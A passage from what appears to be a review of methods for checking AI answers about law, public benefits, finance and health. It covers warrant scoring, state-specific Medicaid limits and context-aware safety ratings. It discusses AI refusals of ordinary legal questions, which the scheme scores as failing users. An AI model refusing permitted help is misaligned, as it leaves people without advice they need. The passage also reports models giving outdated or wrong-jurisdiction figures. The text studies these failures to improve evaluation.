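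No label is specifically for cases where a fact about the asker is missing. For example, if someone asks for an appeal deadline without naming the other party, Rule 4 fully addresses the question, but the correct date still can't be determined. The scheme handles this mainly by scoring whether the answer asks for the missing fact.

### Scoring what the answer does

An answer can contain only supported statements and still be useless. Replying "I cannot provide legal advice" won't cause the asker to miss a deadline, but it gives them no help in meeting it. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US. It found that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems, so many people who receive such a refusal may have nowhere else to ask.

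The scheme therefore gives each answer a separate score for its behaviour. A response can combine any of six acts.

- **Answer:** state the rule that the authority supports.
- **Narrow:** limit a broad rule to the cases it covers.
- **Ask:** request a fact that would change the answer.
- **Warn:** point out a mistake that could cause legal harm.
- **Correct:** fix a false premise in the question.
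- **Abstain:** decline a particular claim that the available sources and facts can't support.

Annotators decide which acts a question calls for, and F1 measures how well the acts in the response match them. Suppose the VA question calls for answering, narrowing and warning. "Yes, you have 30 days" only answers, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 on this item is 0.5, which is too high for a false deadline. A refusal that only abstains would score zero, so F1 alone would rank the false deadline above the refusal.

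Vetoes prevent this by giving a response zero for behaviour if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law on a high-risk question. The same applies to unsupported statements about eligibility, the choice of court, immigration consequences and several other matters. A response gets limited credit if it asks a useful question but also overclaims, or if it refuses to answer at all when it could give a narrower answer. Benchmark builders must set these rules before scoring so that graders can't invent them after seeing an answer.

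A further measure weights errors in claims by the harm they could cause. If *E* is the set of consequential claims extracted from a response and *w(c)* is the weight of a claim, the error is

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in E}w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[c\text{ is unsupported, overbroad or out of scope}]}{\sum_{c\in E}w(c)}.$$

The proposal has three levels of risk and puts deadlines in the highest, but it doesn't give the levels numerical weights. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 9, an answer might contain a wrong deadline (9), correct advice about what the notice should contain (3) and a correct low-risk statement (1). Its weighted error would be 9/13, or 69%, although only one of the three claims is wrong. FActScore would count the three claims equally.

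The weighted error can't replace the behaviour score, because a refusal may contain no consequential claims. The denominator is then zero, and the measure doesn't show that the response failed the user.

### What the pilot tested

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the scheme on six prompts. Besides the VA question, they wrote a near-identical one about a private company and four others:

- why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she had joined the majority;
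- whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls challenges to abortion restrictions, when *Dobbs* overruled that case;
- whether a bankruptcy appeal deadline is jurisdictional;
- how many days a tenant has to file a claim over broken heating, with no location given.

For each prompt, they wrote three short outputs by hand. One stated a default rule, one refused in broad terms, and one gave a suitably narrowed answer. They extracted 42 claim-authority pairs from the resulting 18 outputs. The table counts the labels printed with those outputs.

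| Measure | Default answers passing | Refusals passing | Narrowed answers passing | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Source is on topic | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Source supports the sentence | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 13 of 18 (72.2%) |
| Full warrant | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 13 of 18 (72.2%) |
| Response is adequate | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 18 (38.9%) |

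This table gives sentence support and full warrant as percentages of outputs. The pilot's summary gives them as rates over the 42 pairs, so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable. Five default answers failed on sentence support; three had partial support and two had none. The default answer that passed every measure was the 30-day answer in the private-company case.

The first two rows are 100% by design, because every output avoids invented sources and stays on topic. They show that an answer can pass these checks and still be wrong. None of the percentages estimates how often deployed systems fail, because the pilot involved no chatbot and used prompts chosen to expose the difference.

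The test was meant to show whether the labels can be told apart. In these outputs, existence and relevance clearly differ from warrant, and the refusals show that warrant differs from an adequate response. Sentence support is less clearly distinct from full warrant. All 13 outputs that passed on support also passed on warrant, and the other five passed on neither. The two measures differ only if partial support counts as a pass.

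The VA question and its private-company counterpart come closest to testing whether a verifier uses the asker's facts, but their default answers are also worded differently. The default answer has the phrase "a federal civil case" in the VA version and "an ordinary federal civil case" in the private-company version. A verifier that never saw the question could use the word "ordinary" to reject one answer and accept the other. The test would be fairer if both answers had identical wording.

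The correct answers to three of the six prompts (the VA, private-company and tenant questions) depend on the asker's circumstances. The Ginsburg and *Casey* questions each have one answer for everyone who asks on the same date. The bankruptcy question mostly tests whether a source supports a legal description.

### Objections to warrant scoring

Taranukhin and Shwartz say that neither of two existing benchmarks, LegalHalBench and CitaLaw, scores the full combination of claim, authority, context and behaviour. LegalHalBench uses 1,988 Chinese legal questions to check whether cited statutes are real and relevant and whether legal claims are true. CitaLaw aligns citations with sentences and compares the circumstances, illegal acts and decisions in legal answers. Thomson Reuters (2026), a legal publisher, has since described CoCoBench, which scores whether a cited passage supports a claim. This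 detects real citations attached to the wrong proposition, but to recognise the VA error, the grader must also compare the passage with the user's case.

The objection has some force, because the pilot gives little evidence that full warrant finds errors that a strict support check with access to the user's question would miss. The stronger case for the scheme is that it records why an answer failed and whether a better response was available. Taranukhin and Shwartz write that the agenda is less urgent if warrant records rarely change how systems rank or what developers think went wrong.

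Retrieving the relevant law may not solve the problem, because a model can still overstate a real source. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools with retrieval, and UNC Law Library gives their hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. Some errors involved bankruptcy deadlines, which the tools called jurisdictional based on material that was merely on topic. Research presented in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found a similar gap in checking. The best agent reliably detected non-existent cases but struggled with misquotations and with filings that misrepresented a source's content.

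These results support the reply in general, though current tools may do better than the ones Magesh and colleagues tested. Retrieval may well be enough for the VA question, because the exception comes right after the 30-day rule and a capable model given the question and all of Rule 4 could apply it. A model is more likely to miss the exception if a search tool returns only the first paragraph, or if the exception is in another document. Error rates also vary by place, which is another reason not to generalise from a single federal rule.

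A third objection is that law is too contested for reliable labels. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues similarly that many legal tasks may have no single accepted answer, and so no standard for calling an output a hallucination. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label such questions "unsettled", credit a system for identifying the conflict, and penalise it for presenting one side as settled.

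The 60-day rule itself has been contested. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dismissed Ronald Conner's appeal as late but withdrew the dismissal on reconsideration, according to Justia's *United States v. Conner* (2018). According to the opinion, in Hall Approved's *United States v. Ronald Conner*, an earlier Supreme Court decision had settled a conflict over cases where the government had an interest but wasn't a party. That decision left open whether the 60 days always apply when the government is a party. The Fifth Circuit concluded that its own 1999 precedent no longer held after the 2011 changes to the rule and the statute.

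The reply works reasonably well for deadlines because a cautious answer can avoid the dispute. If it is unclear whether 30 or 60 days applies, the answer can explain the uncertainty and recommend filing within 30 days, which meets both deadlines. Many other legal questions have no option that is safe under every reading. For those, the "unsettled" label is useful only if annotators agree on when the law is unsettled. The pilot can't measure that agreement because nothing in it was labeled by more than one annotator.

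The most practical objection is the amount of expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a benchmark of 250 prompts, with three sample outputs per prompt and 1,500 to 3,000 claim–authority pairs. The first annotation takes 10 to 20 minutes per prompt, and legal review of difficult items adds 20 to 40 minutes. The total allows for a full review of every prompt but excludes the time needed to write guidelines and store copies of the sources. They compare it with the more than 200 hours of professional review behind LegalHalBench, and argue that answer-level grading takes less work because it hides the risks of deployment.

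The estimate is plausible for a narrow set such as federal appeal deadlines, but much of the work would have to be repeated for each new system, because the claims in its answers need extracting, linking to sources and labelling. At the same rate per output, one answer to each of the 250 prompts would take about 42 to 83 hours. A language model could propose the labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm those on high-risk claims, and every deadline is high-risk. They suggest a smaller benchmark as a next step, with 20 to 50 prompts, outputs from several public systems and two annotators for each item. With three outputs per prompt, this would take roughly 20 to 100 hours at their rates.

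## Income limits that differ between 51 US jurisdictions

The 30-day appeal period is right for most federal civil cases, but some advice has no figure that is right for most people. For example, Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, has income limits that differ from state to state. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two language models for these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. When a model gave a wrong figure, Feng looked for another state where it would have been right. The study tests how models answer questions rather than how they check claims, but Feng needed a checker to score the answers, and a simpler one would have attributed many errors to the wrong cause.

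### Three limits in every jurisdiction

Each question has the form "As of July 2025, what is [quantity] in [state]?" The quantity is one of three income limits. The first is the highest limit for pregnancy coverage under Medicaid or the related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), the second is the highest Medicaid or CHIP limit for a child under one, and the third is Medicaid's limit for parents and other relatives who care for a child.

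The answers are percentages of the federal poverty level, an official income figure that depends on household size and changes every year. Medicaid disregards income worth 5 percentage points when it compares an applicant's income with the highest limit that could cover them, so a limit of 133% works like 138%. Some tables add the 5 points and others don't, so Feng specified in each question which figure to give. The pregnancy and infant questions ask for the limit with the 5 points, and the parent question asks for the limit without them.

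Three income limits in each of 51 jurisdictions make 153 items. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each item twice, without search or other tools and with little or no reasoning, so the results reflect what the models recall from training. A chatbot that looks up the limit may do much better.

The correct answers come from a data book by the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC). For example, MACPAC's *Medicaid Income Eligibility Levels as a Percentage of the Federal Poverty Level* (2026) lists income limits for parents of 41% of the poverty level in Iowa, 14% in Indiana and 133% in Connecticut. Feng compared the pregnancy and infant values with tables from KFF, a health policy organisation, and 101 of 102 matched. The parent values lack this confirmation because they depend on MACPAC's conversion of dollar amounts into percentages.

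Each quantity has between 30 and 36 different values across the 51 jurisdictions, and no value is correct in more than six of them. A verifier without the user's context must therefore either reject each state's correct limit or also accept it for users in states where it is wrong.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Feng's scoring program compares each answer with a list of possible explanations and stops at the first match. The table applies the list to Indiana's parent standard.

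| Order | Category | Example for Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreadable | No usable number |
| 2 | Correct | 14% |
| 3 | The state's current value under the other convention | 19%, which includes the 5 points |
| 4 | The state's own value from an earlier data book (2018–2024) | 16%, the standard in 2022 |
| 5 | A federal figure | 100%, 133% or 138% |
| 6 | Another state's current value, under either convention | 68%, Colorado's parent standard |
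| 7 | Unsupported | Any other number |

Answers that follow the other convention count as neither correct answers nor errors. An answer counts as reproducible only if the model gave the same value both times, which screens out one-off guesses.

The order favours explanations that involve the state in the question. For example, if a model recalled Iowa's limit for a state that once had the same limit, the program would label the answer outdated. Feng fixed the categories before collecting the reported data, and reran Claude because its earlier answers had helped shape the design.

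### What the models got wrong

Accuracy over the 102 responses to each question was as follows.

| Limit | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 59% | 57% |
| Infant | 48% | 68% |
| Parent | 21% | 28% |

Both models did worst on the parent standard, largely because they gave old figures. Many states set this standard in dollars, so the percentage falls when the poverty level rises. For example, a limit of $500 a month is 40% of a poverty level of $1,250 but 38% of $1,300. Iowa's standard was 44% in July 2024, according to MACPAC's *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Levels* (2024), and 41% a year later. Other limits changed more. Connecticut's parent standard fell from 155% to 133%, and Alaska's pregnancy limit rose from 200% in MACPAC's 2024 edition to 225% in its 2026 edition.

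Twelve of Claude's reproducible answers about parent limits and 13 of GPT's matched earlier values. Another nine from Claude and six from GPT were right under the other convention, which KFF uses for parent limits. Accepting either convention would raise both models' accuracy on this question to about 40%.

Claude reproducibly gave another state's current value for 10 of the 153 items, and GPT did so for 25. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% for infants in New Mexico. For pregnancy coverage in Louisiana, it gave 259%, which is Maryland's limit without the 5-point income disregard. Values from other states make up 20% of Claude's 51 reproducible errors and 40% of GPT's 62.

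The counts of 10 and 25 make the difference between the models look clearer than it is. GPT repeated its answer on 93% of items and Claude on 77%, so more of Claude's errors failed the reproducibility test. Counting a substitution in either repeat gives 27 for Claude and 34 for GPT, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Some of the matches may also be coincidences. GPT gave 40 reproducible wrong answers that neither the state's own values nor the federal figures explain; 25 matched another state's limit and 15 matched none. Blind guessing would produce about the same split if roughly 60% of plausible guesses equal some other state's limit, and Feng doesn't estimate that percentage. A separate test looked for limits that a model gave correctly for one state and also gave for others. It found no significant effect, but only 35 states had a value distinctive enough to use, so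 the test could easily have missed one. The study therefore shows that models give figures that belong to other states, but not that they confuse one state with another.

### Oklahoma's 41% and Indiana's 218%

A simpler scoring program would attribute a wrong answer to another state whenever the answer equals that state's limit. It would count 37 substitutions for Claude and 47 for GPT. The counts fall as the program checks more records for the state in the question.

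| Records of the asked state that the program checks first | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer only | 37 | 47 |
| Also the other convention and three editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| The other convention and every edition from 2018 to 2024 (main result) | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

Feng concludes that simple matching inflates the count by a factor of three to five, based on comparing the first row with the last. Compared with the main result, simple matching inflates the count by a factor of 3.7 for Claude and 1.9 for GPT.

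Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma was 41%, which may just be out of date, since that was Oklahoma's standard in 2018. It is also Iowa's current standard, so simply matching the answer against current standards would suggest that Claude had mixed up the two states. Iowa's standard was 44% a year earlier, so a program using the July 2024 table would not have connected the answer with Iowa.

Claude also gave 218% for a limit in Indiana. No Indiana value from 2018 to 2025 explains this figure, but it equals Kentucky's limit, so it still counts as a substitution. It also equals New York's limit without the 5 points, so even complete records can't show which state it came from, if either.

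An outdated limit and another state's limit are both wrong for the person asking, and a checker can reject either using only the current limit for that person's state. Whoever fixes the system also needs to know which error occurred, because an outdated limit calls for newer data, while another state's limit suggests that a step in the pipeline may have lost the state's name.

### Looking up the right value

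Checking claims about income limits requires reference data indexed by quantity, place, date and reporting convention, because the correct value depends on all four. For example, Indiana's income standard for parents has at least six values.

| Date | Without the 5 points | With the 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16% | 21% |
| July 2024 | 15% | 20% |
| July 2025 | 14% | 19% |

"The limit for parents is 19%" is therefore wrong as an answer to Feng's question, but right for Indiana in July 2025 if the figure includes the 5 points. Decontextualization should add the place, date and convention (whether the 5 points are included) to the claim. If the answer doesn't give the convention, the checker can compare the figure with both values and report which one it matches.

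Each value also needs a start date and, once a new value replaces it, an end date. MACPAC's 2026 tables list the limits for July 2025. The checker can use them to confirm a claim about that month, but someone asking in October 2026 needs the limit in force then. Until the checker finds a newer table, its verdict on the current limit should be undetermined.

The correct published limit may not be enough to determine whether a user qualifies. Suppose a mother in Kansas has an income of 35% of the poverty level. The published limit for parents there is 33%, and MACPAC lists no coverage for other adults aged 19 to 64. If no other group covers her, the 5-point disregard raises her effective limit from 33% to 38%, so her income is low enough. "The limit for parents in Kansas is 33%" is true, but she could wrongly conclude from it that she shouldn't apply.

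A father in Indiana with an income at 50% of the federal poverty level exceeds the state's 14% limit for parents, but he could still qualify under its 133% limit for other adults. Telling him that his income is too high for Medicaid would be an applicability error, even though the 14% figure is correct. A checker must compare his income with the limit for every group that could include him. A program can do this once someone has written the rules as code.

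### Noticing that a claim needs a place

A checker has to detect that an answer depends on place before it can look up the local value. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions from 86 countries, sorted by how the answer depends on region. A question is "region-conditional" if people could plausibly ask it in several regions and the right answer would vary with local rules. Typical subjects are speed limits, voting ages and tax thresholds.

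The instructions first test whether the answer depends on local rules, so a question that names a country can still be region-conditional. "What is the parent income limit in Oklahoma?" has one right answer on a given date, but it is region-conditional because Iowa's rules set a different limit. "What is the capital of Oklahoma?" also has a different answer for Iowa, but not because of a local rule, so it falls into another category. A checker needs to know the place in both cases, so it can leave out the part of the test about rules.

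GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 matched their label on 89.5% of those. These figures combine all four categories, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.5 misses a region-conditional question. Missing one is the more serious error for a checker, because it would then judge a local claim as if it held everywhere.

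The benchmark tests how well models answer questions. When the country was named and the question was in its original language, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 77.7% of region-conditional questions and 81.1% of questions whose answer is the same everywhere. GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% and 78.7%. Romanou and colleagues note that a model can fail a region-conditional question by defaulting to the wrong jurisdiction, but the scores don't show how often this happened.

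The test would be more useful for advice if it covered differences between people as well as places. The maximum dose of paracetamol might be the same in two countries but different for a 45 kg adult and a 70 kg adult. A checker could assess whether another person asking the same question might need a different answer.

### The same facts in China, California and Germany

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about the same facts under three legal systems. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

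The dataset has 6,149 items on 55 legal issues. For some items, the model gives the outcome in one place, and for others it chooses the correct combination of three outcomes. In a matching task, it assigns the right outcome to each place from a pool of possible outcomes. All three tasks test answering, but matching is closest to checking because the model must determine where a given conclusion applies.

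| Model | One place | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the outcomes and still fail to connect them with the right legal system. They kept an item in the dataset only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on its answer, and legal reviewers then checked it. This filter favours easy items, which helps explain the near-perfect scores on the first two tasks but makes it puzzling that newer versions of two of these models failed more than half of the matching items.

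GPT-5.6's accuracy for each place was between 46.6% and 50.7%, only slightly above the 43.7% for getting all three right. If these percentages cover the same items, it got all three places wrong in at least three-quarters of the items it failed. A model that had only swapped two countries would still have got the third right. Answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise could also produce this pattern, so the matching scores are weak evidence of legal confusion until someone reads the failed answers.

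### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how well GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro know the law in three cities. They rewrote 100 legal problems from Reddit to remove local details, then asked the models about each problem in each city. The models had to cite and summarise a specific provision, and two lawyers checked the summaries against the actual provisions.

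The lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Counting only major errors, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%. The models date from late 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the ranking suggests that a test in one city is a poor guide to reliability in another. Among the Sydney responses, all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained an error, compared with 39% of the 33 that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller places, but they didn't test this.

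They also ran every prompt ten times and evaluated the most common response. Responses that recurred more often had fewer errors. The researchers therefore propose treating repetition as a sign of reliability. But in Feng's results, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong income limit twice for 62 of 153 items. A checker that only asks a model the same question again can confirm a mistake that the model makes every time.

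### Gaps in an official table

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The tools produce statutory surveys, which compare one point of law across many states. This is another test of answering, but the tools retrieve the law instead of relying on memory. The correct answers came from tables that US Labor Department lawyers spend about six months compiling. STARA, a research tool that some of the study's authors helped develop, scored 83%. Lexis+ AI scored 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

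The researchers reviewed the 181 cases where STARA had answered "yes" and the official table listed "no". STARA was right in 135 of them, because the Labor Department had missed a provision. It made reasoning errors in 44 and cited the wrong state's law in two. The review raised STARA's score to 92%, but the other tools weren't fully reviewed, so the fair comparison is still between STARA's earlier score of 83% and the others' 64% and 58%.

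If the table a checker relies on has no entry for a rule in some state, whoever compiled the table may have found that no such rule exists or may have overlooked the rule. Unless the table distinguishes these cases, the checker should return an undetermined verdict when an entry is missing.

Some of STARA's errors involved dates. It described Michigan's weekly benefit as 67% of after-tax wages, based on a provision that is still in the state's code but covers only benefit years that began before October 2000. The state and citation were correct, and only the dates in the text show that the provision no longer applies to new claims. Afane and colleagues point out that the benchmark's questions didn't specify whether expired provisions should count.

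Reviewers found two wrong-state citations in STARA's answers to 1,647 questions, compared with 10 and 25 substitutions among Feng's 153 items. Searching the correct state's law probably helps, but the comparison is rough because the reviewers checked only STARA's apparent errors. They would have missed cases where it cited the wrong state but still correctly answered "yes".

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models guide people through SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Claude Fable 5 did best on the original version, answering 71.7% of questions correctly. Vals AI has since revised the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 led the new version with 76.9% on 12 October 2026. The company found that how models use their tools matters more than what they already know, because SNAP rules change constantly. This benchmark also tests answering, and its overall score doesn't show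 how many wrong answers would have been right in another state.

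## Financial and health advice rated with and without the user's profile

Advice about money or health can harm someone who follows it even if every statement in it is true. This makes it harder to judge than an income limit, which is either right or wrong for the state where the user lives. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of a plan for getting in shape before a big event. The plan's advice to eat slightly smaller portions is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

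In two studies, a language model rated the same answers for safety with and without a profile of the user. In one, adding the profile lowered ratings for highly vulnerable users by about two points out of seven. In the other, about a quarter of the conversations that the model had rated safe without the profile became high-risk with it. A lower rating doesn't always mean that a claim is false for the user, and part of the drop may come from how the researchers instructed the model.

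### Profiles, questions and the rating scale

*Safe for Whom?* is the conference version of a study that Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) first released as *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance and used language models to turn them into questions that anyone might ask. Two researchers chose 48 of the questions, six for each of eight themes, such as debt management and diet. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered these without any information about the user.

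People on Prolific, an online research platform, wrote the profiles. They had postgraduate degrees and said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. For each theme, they invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described them by 14 factors, including age, income, debt, savings, health and family situation. A high-vulnerability client had several problems that compounded one another, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each theme, 72 in all.

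The writer of each profile first had to describe the risks that unsafe advice on the theme would pose to the client. Like the exam questions about patients, these profiles probably contain the fact that matters, so the scores are better evidence of how badly generic advice can fit someone than of how often it fits badly.

OpenAI's o3 model rated all the answers, with no human raters, using two prompts. The context-blind prompt contained the question and the answer, and the context-aware prompt added the user's profile. With both prompts, o3 scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, such as warnings and referrals. It combined these scores into an overall rating from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), where 3 means "somewhat unsafe" and 5 means "safe".

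| Answers | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

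A high-vulnerability profile lowered the mean rating by 1.8 to 2.2 points, while a low-vulnerability profile raised it slightly. Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across models and subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge, o3, is reliable. But o3 rated every answer, so a bias in o3 or its prompt would also produce a similar pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of validation by human experts is a fundamental limitation.

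### What the profile changed for James

One high-vulnerability profile describes James, a 42-year-old single father of two who earns about $18,000 a year from delivery driving and odd jobs. He has no savings and owes $3,500 on high-interest credit cards. The question is what to do with a small inheritance when the user is unsure whether to save or invest it.

The chatbot's advice is to put the full amount in a high-yield savings account for now, then build an emergency fund, pay off any debt that costs more than about 7–8% a year, and invest whatever isn't needed for at least five years. It also mentions Treasury bills, retirement accounts and several other products. The answer scored 5 when rated without the user's profile and 2 or 3 when rated with it.

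The main objection is that James would lose money while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues assume that savings earn about 4% and card debt costs more than 20%. At those rates, every month that he keeps $3,500 in savings instead of paying off the cards costs him at least

$$\frac{3500\times(0.20-0.04)}{12}\approx \$47.$$

The answer tells James to pay off the cards, but it lists the emergency fund first. It recommends that someone with an irregular income save 6 to 12 months of essential expenses. If James spends everything he earns, that is $9,000 to $18,000, so he might use up the inheritance before he reaches the debt. The order would hardly matter for someone with savings and no debt.

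Kempermann and colleagues also argue that the list of financial products could overwhelm James, who has limited technical literacy, and make him put off repaying the debt. This prediction about his behaviour may be right, but a verifier can't look it up the way it could look up an interest rate.

### When users describe their circumstances

To test whether the chatbots would give better answers if users said more about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings of the 14 factors. Ten professionals per theme ranked the factors by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

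For high-vulnerability users, the context-aware ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4. With five facts chosen for relevance, the gap between the context-blind and context-aware ratings fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from more than 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure helps but isn't enough.

The gap between ratings with and without the profile is an imperfect measure of improvement because the context-blind judge still sees the user's question. When the question contains five facts about the user, that judge may use them to rate an unsuitable answer lower, which narrows the gap even if the answer is no better.

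The two ways of choosing facts produced no significant difference, but the experiment had little chance of finding one because the lists were so similar. On average, the two lists of five facts shared 4.5 in health and 3.75 in finance. Income, savings and debt came first on both lists for James's theme, so he would have told the chatbot about his cards by giving only the first three facts on either list. The users were also predicting what they would disclose, and they may type something different in practice.

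More information about the user can also introduce new errors. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 30 requests for advice, with and without facts about ten invented users. Every model gave harmful advice less often when it had the facts, with Claude Sonnet 4's rate falling from 4.7% to 2.0% of answers. But the share of answers with fabricated information rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, depending on the model. An overall safety score could therefore improve while the number of false claims increased.

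### Profiles built from real ChatGPT histories

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same rating method to real conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their complete histories from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

GPT-5-mini builds the profiles by reading the user's messages in each conversation and recording lasting facts relevant to health under 12 headings, such as physical health, mental state, family life and income. The profile for a conversation combines the facts from all of that user's earlier conversations, without duplicates. ChatGPT may not have had access to those earlier conversations when it answered.

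Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated each health-related response twice. In the context-blind pass, it received up to five exchanges from the same conversation. In the context-aware pass, it also received the user's profile and had to summarise it before rating the response. Each conversation took the score of its lowest-rated response, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. The comparison covers the 5,657 conversations that had a profile, which came from 427 users.

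| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile | Low-risk conversations that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |
| All | 5,657 | 29.3% | 44.9% | 25.8% |

The mean score fell by 0.69 points. Depending on the country, between 34% and 41% of conversations scored lower with the profile, and between 12% and 14% scored higher.

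Some ratings would change even if the judge scored the same material twice, and the study doesn't report a repeat scoring. Its totals imply that about 1,030 conversations moved from low-risk to high-risk and about 150 moved the other way. If random variation moves equal numbers in each direction, it can explain at most about 150 of the 1,030 moves to high-risk.

Ratings of fitness conversations changed most when the judge saw the user's profile. The share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, to between 55% and 68%. In one conversation, a user asked about muscle toning and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting exercises. The score fell from 6 to 1 because the profile mentioned surgery on the small intestine, which in the judge's view made a hernia or internal tearing a serious risk.

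Errors in the profiles could also lower scores. The extraction prompt instructs GPT-5-mini to treat the whole conversation as describing the user, but people also ask about others. In Nigeria, for example, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent. If a mother asks about her son's asthma, GPT-5-mini may add asthma to her own profile. No rule removes a condition from the profile after the user recovers. The judge's prompt includes a warning that the extracted phrases may be contradictory or inaccurate, but the judge often cannot identify which ones are wrong.

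Roy Chowdhury and Garimella validated some steps more thoroughly than others.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the kind of health question | One author labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's labels | 82% agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.78) |
| Extracting profile facts | Inspection of the profiles while refining the prompt | No accuracy figure |
| Context-blind rating | One author examined 128 high-risk conversations | A specific failure in all 128 |
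| Context-aware rating | Comparison of the judge's three component scores with and without the profile | All three moved towards higher risk |

The author who examined the 128 conversations knew that the judge had flagged them. Someone looking for a fault in an answer that a model has flagged as dangerous will usually find one, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than a blind comparison with low-risk conversations would be. The main finding depends on the context-aware ratings, but none of these checks compares those ratings with a doctor's judgement.

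### False claims, missing warnings and unwise advice

An answer can be rated lower with the user's profile than without it because it makes a claim that is false for that user, lacks a warning they need, or recommends something unwise for them without stating anything false. The invented answers below show each problem in James's case.

| Reason for the lower rating | Invented answer | What would fix it |
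|---|---|---|
| False claim | "A 4% savings account will earn you more than your debt costs." This is true for someone whose only debt is a 2% loan. | Correct the claim |
| Missing warning | "A savings account pays about 4%." The answer doesn't mention that card debt costs more. | Add the comparison |
| Unwise advice | "Savings earn less than your cards cost, but you could leave the money there while you decide." | Recommend paying off the cards |

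Claim verification can catch only the false claim. A verifier checks the statements in an answer, so it has nothing to reject when a warning is missing. It can also confirm every statement in the unwise answer, because James could leave the money in savings. A program can compute how much the law lets him contribute to a retirement account, but not whether he should contribute before paying off his credit cards.

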